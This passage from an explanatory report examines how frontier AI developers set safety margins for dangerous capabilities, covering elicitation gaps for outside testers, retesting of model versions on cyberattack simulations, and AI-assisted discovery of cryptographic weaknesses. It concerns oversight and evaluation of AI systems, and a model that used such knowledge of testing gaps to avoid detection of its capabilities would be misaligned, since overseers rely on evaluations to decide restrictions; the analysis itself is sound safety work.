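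The code lets companies decide how large the margin should be. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it also calls for outside testers to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They propose three levels, from only using the model to having full access to its internals. Testers at the lowest level could not fine-tune the model or feed it unusual tokens, so they could easily miss abilities that the developer could find.

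A reasonable margin has to cover at least three things:

margin ≥ g + rT + s

Here g is the elicitation gap, r is the normal rate of progress, T is the time until the next test, and s is an allowance for surprises. Suppose better elicitation is worth two months of normal progress and the company tests every three months. Without an allowance for surprises, the margin would be five months of progress. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so the margin would have to be twelve months to cover a jump like that, or eighteen at the top of Epoch AI's interval. With a margin that large, the company would restrict many models that did not need it.

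OpenAI applied a margin to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It used the safeguards for "High" cybersecurity ability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. SecurityBrief Asia reported that OpenAI had trained the model to identify software vulnerabilities, which was some reason for caution. The security company Irregular then tested the model. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it looked much the same as GPT-5.2 and completed none of the multi-stage attacks. OpenAI may therefore have added the safeguards before they were necessary, but any margin that is large enough will sometimes have that result.

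Margins only help with dangers that the framework covers. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skill, but the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. Anthropic's assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research. The decision depended on the judgement of the people who had seen what the model could do.

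Frameworks may also fail to require any search for new dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on this point because its framework included no open-ended testing for unknown risks before release. That framework also requires a category of risk to be measurable, which makes sense for setting thresholds, but nobody can measure an ability before someone has noticed it.

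Retesting is important even when a model's name stays the same. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview includes outside tests of an early version, which failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version. It completed the Cooling Tower simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's partners had received the newer version in April. For about a month, they were therefore using a model that was better at attacks than the published outside tests suggested.

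A newer model can lack abilities that an older one had. By July, neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 had completed Cooling Tower, although both were stronger than Mythos Preview in other respects. Anthropic tests several versions of each model during training, but may skip some of the most laborious tests if a model is not its most capable overall. Skipping them is safe only if dangerous abilities closely follow general ability.

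Safeguards need broad testing as well, because those that work on ordinary text may not carry over to unusual formats.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before the models did. The companies wrote that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

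It is unclear from the statement whether either company had trained its models for this kind of work, so the discoveries should not count as an example of an unplanned ability. They also differ from the cases in which a test missed something, because both companies were testing their models' abilities in cryptography and found the weaknesses before releasing the models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

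Some public warning had come in July, when all five models that Fluri and colleagues tested broke cryptographic schemes that had no known practical attack. But those results didn't clearly indicate when a model would find weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day.

Outside forecasters will find it hard to learn much from the new discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates, which makes sense while so many systems are still vulnerable. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how quickly the skill developed, how much the researchers contributed, or whether earlier models could have done the same with more time.
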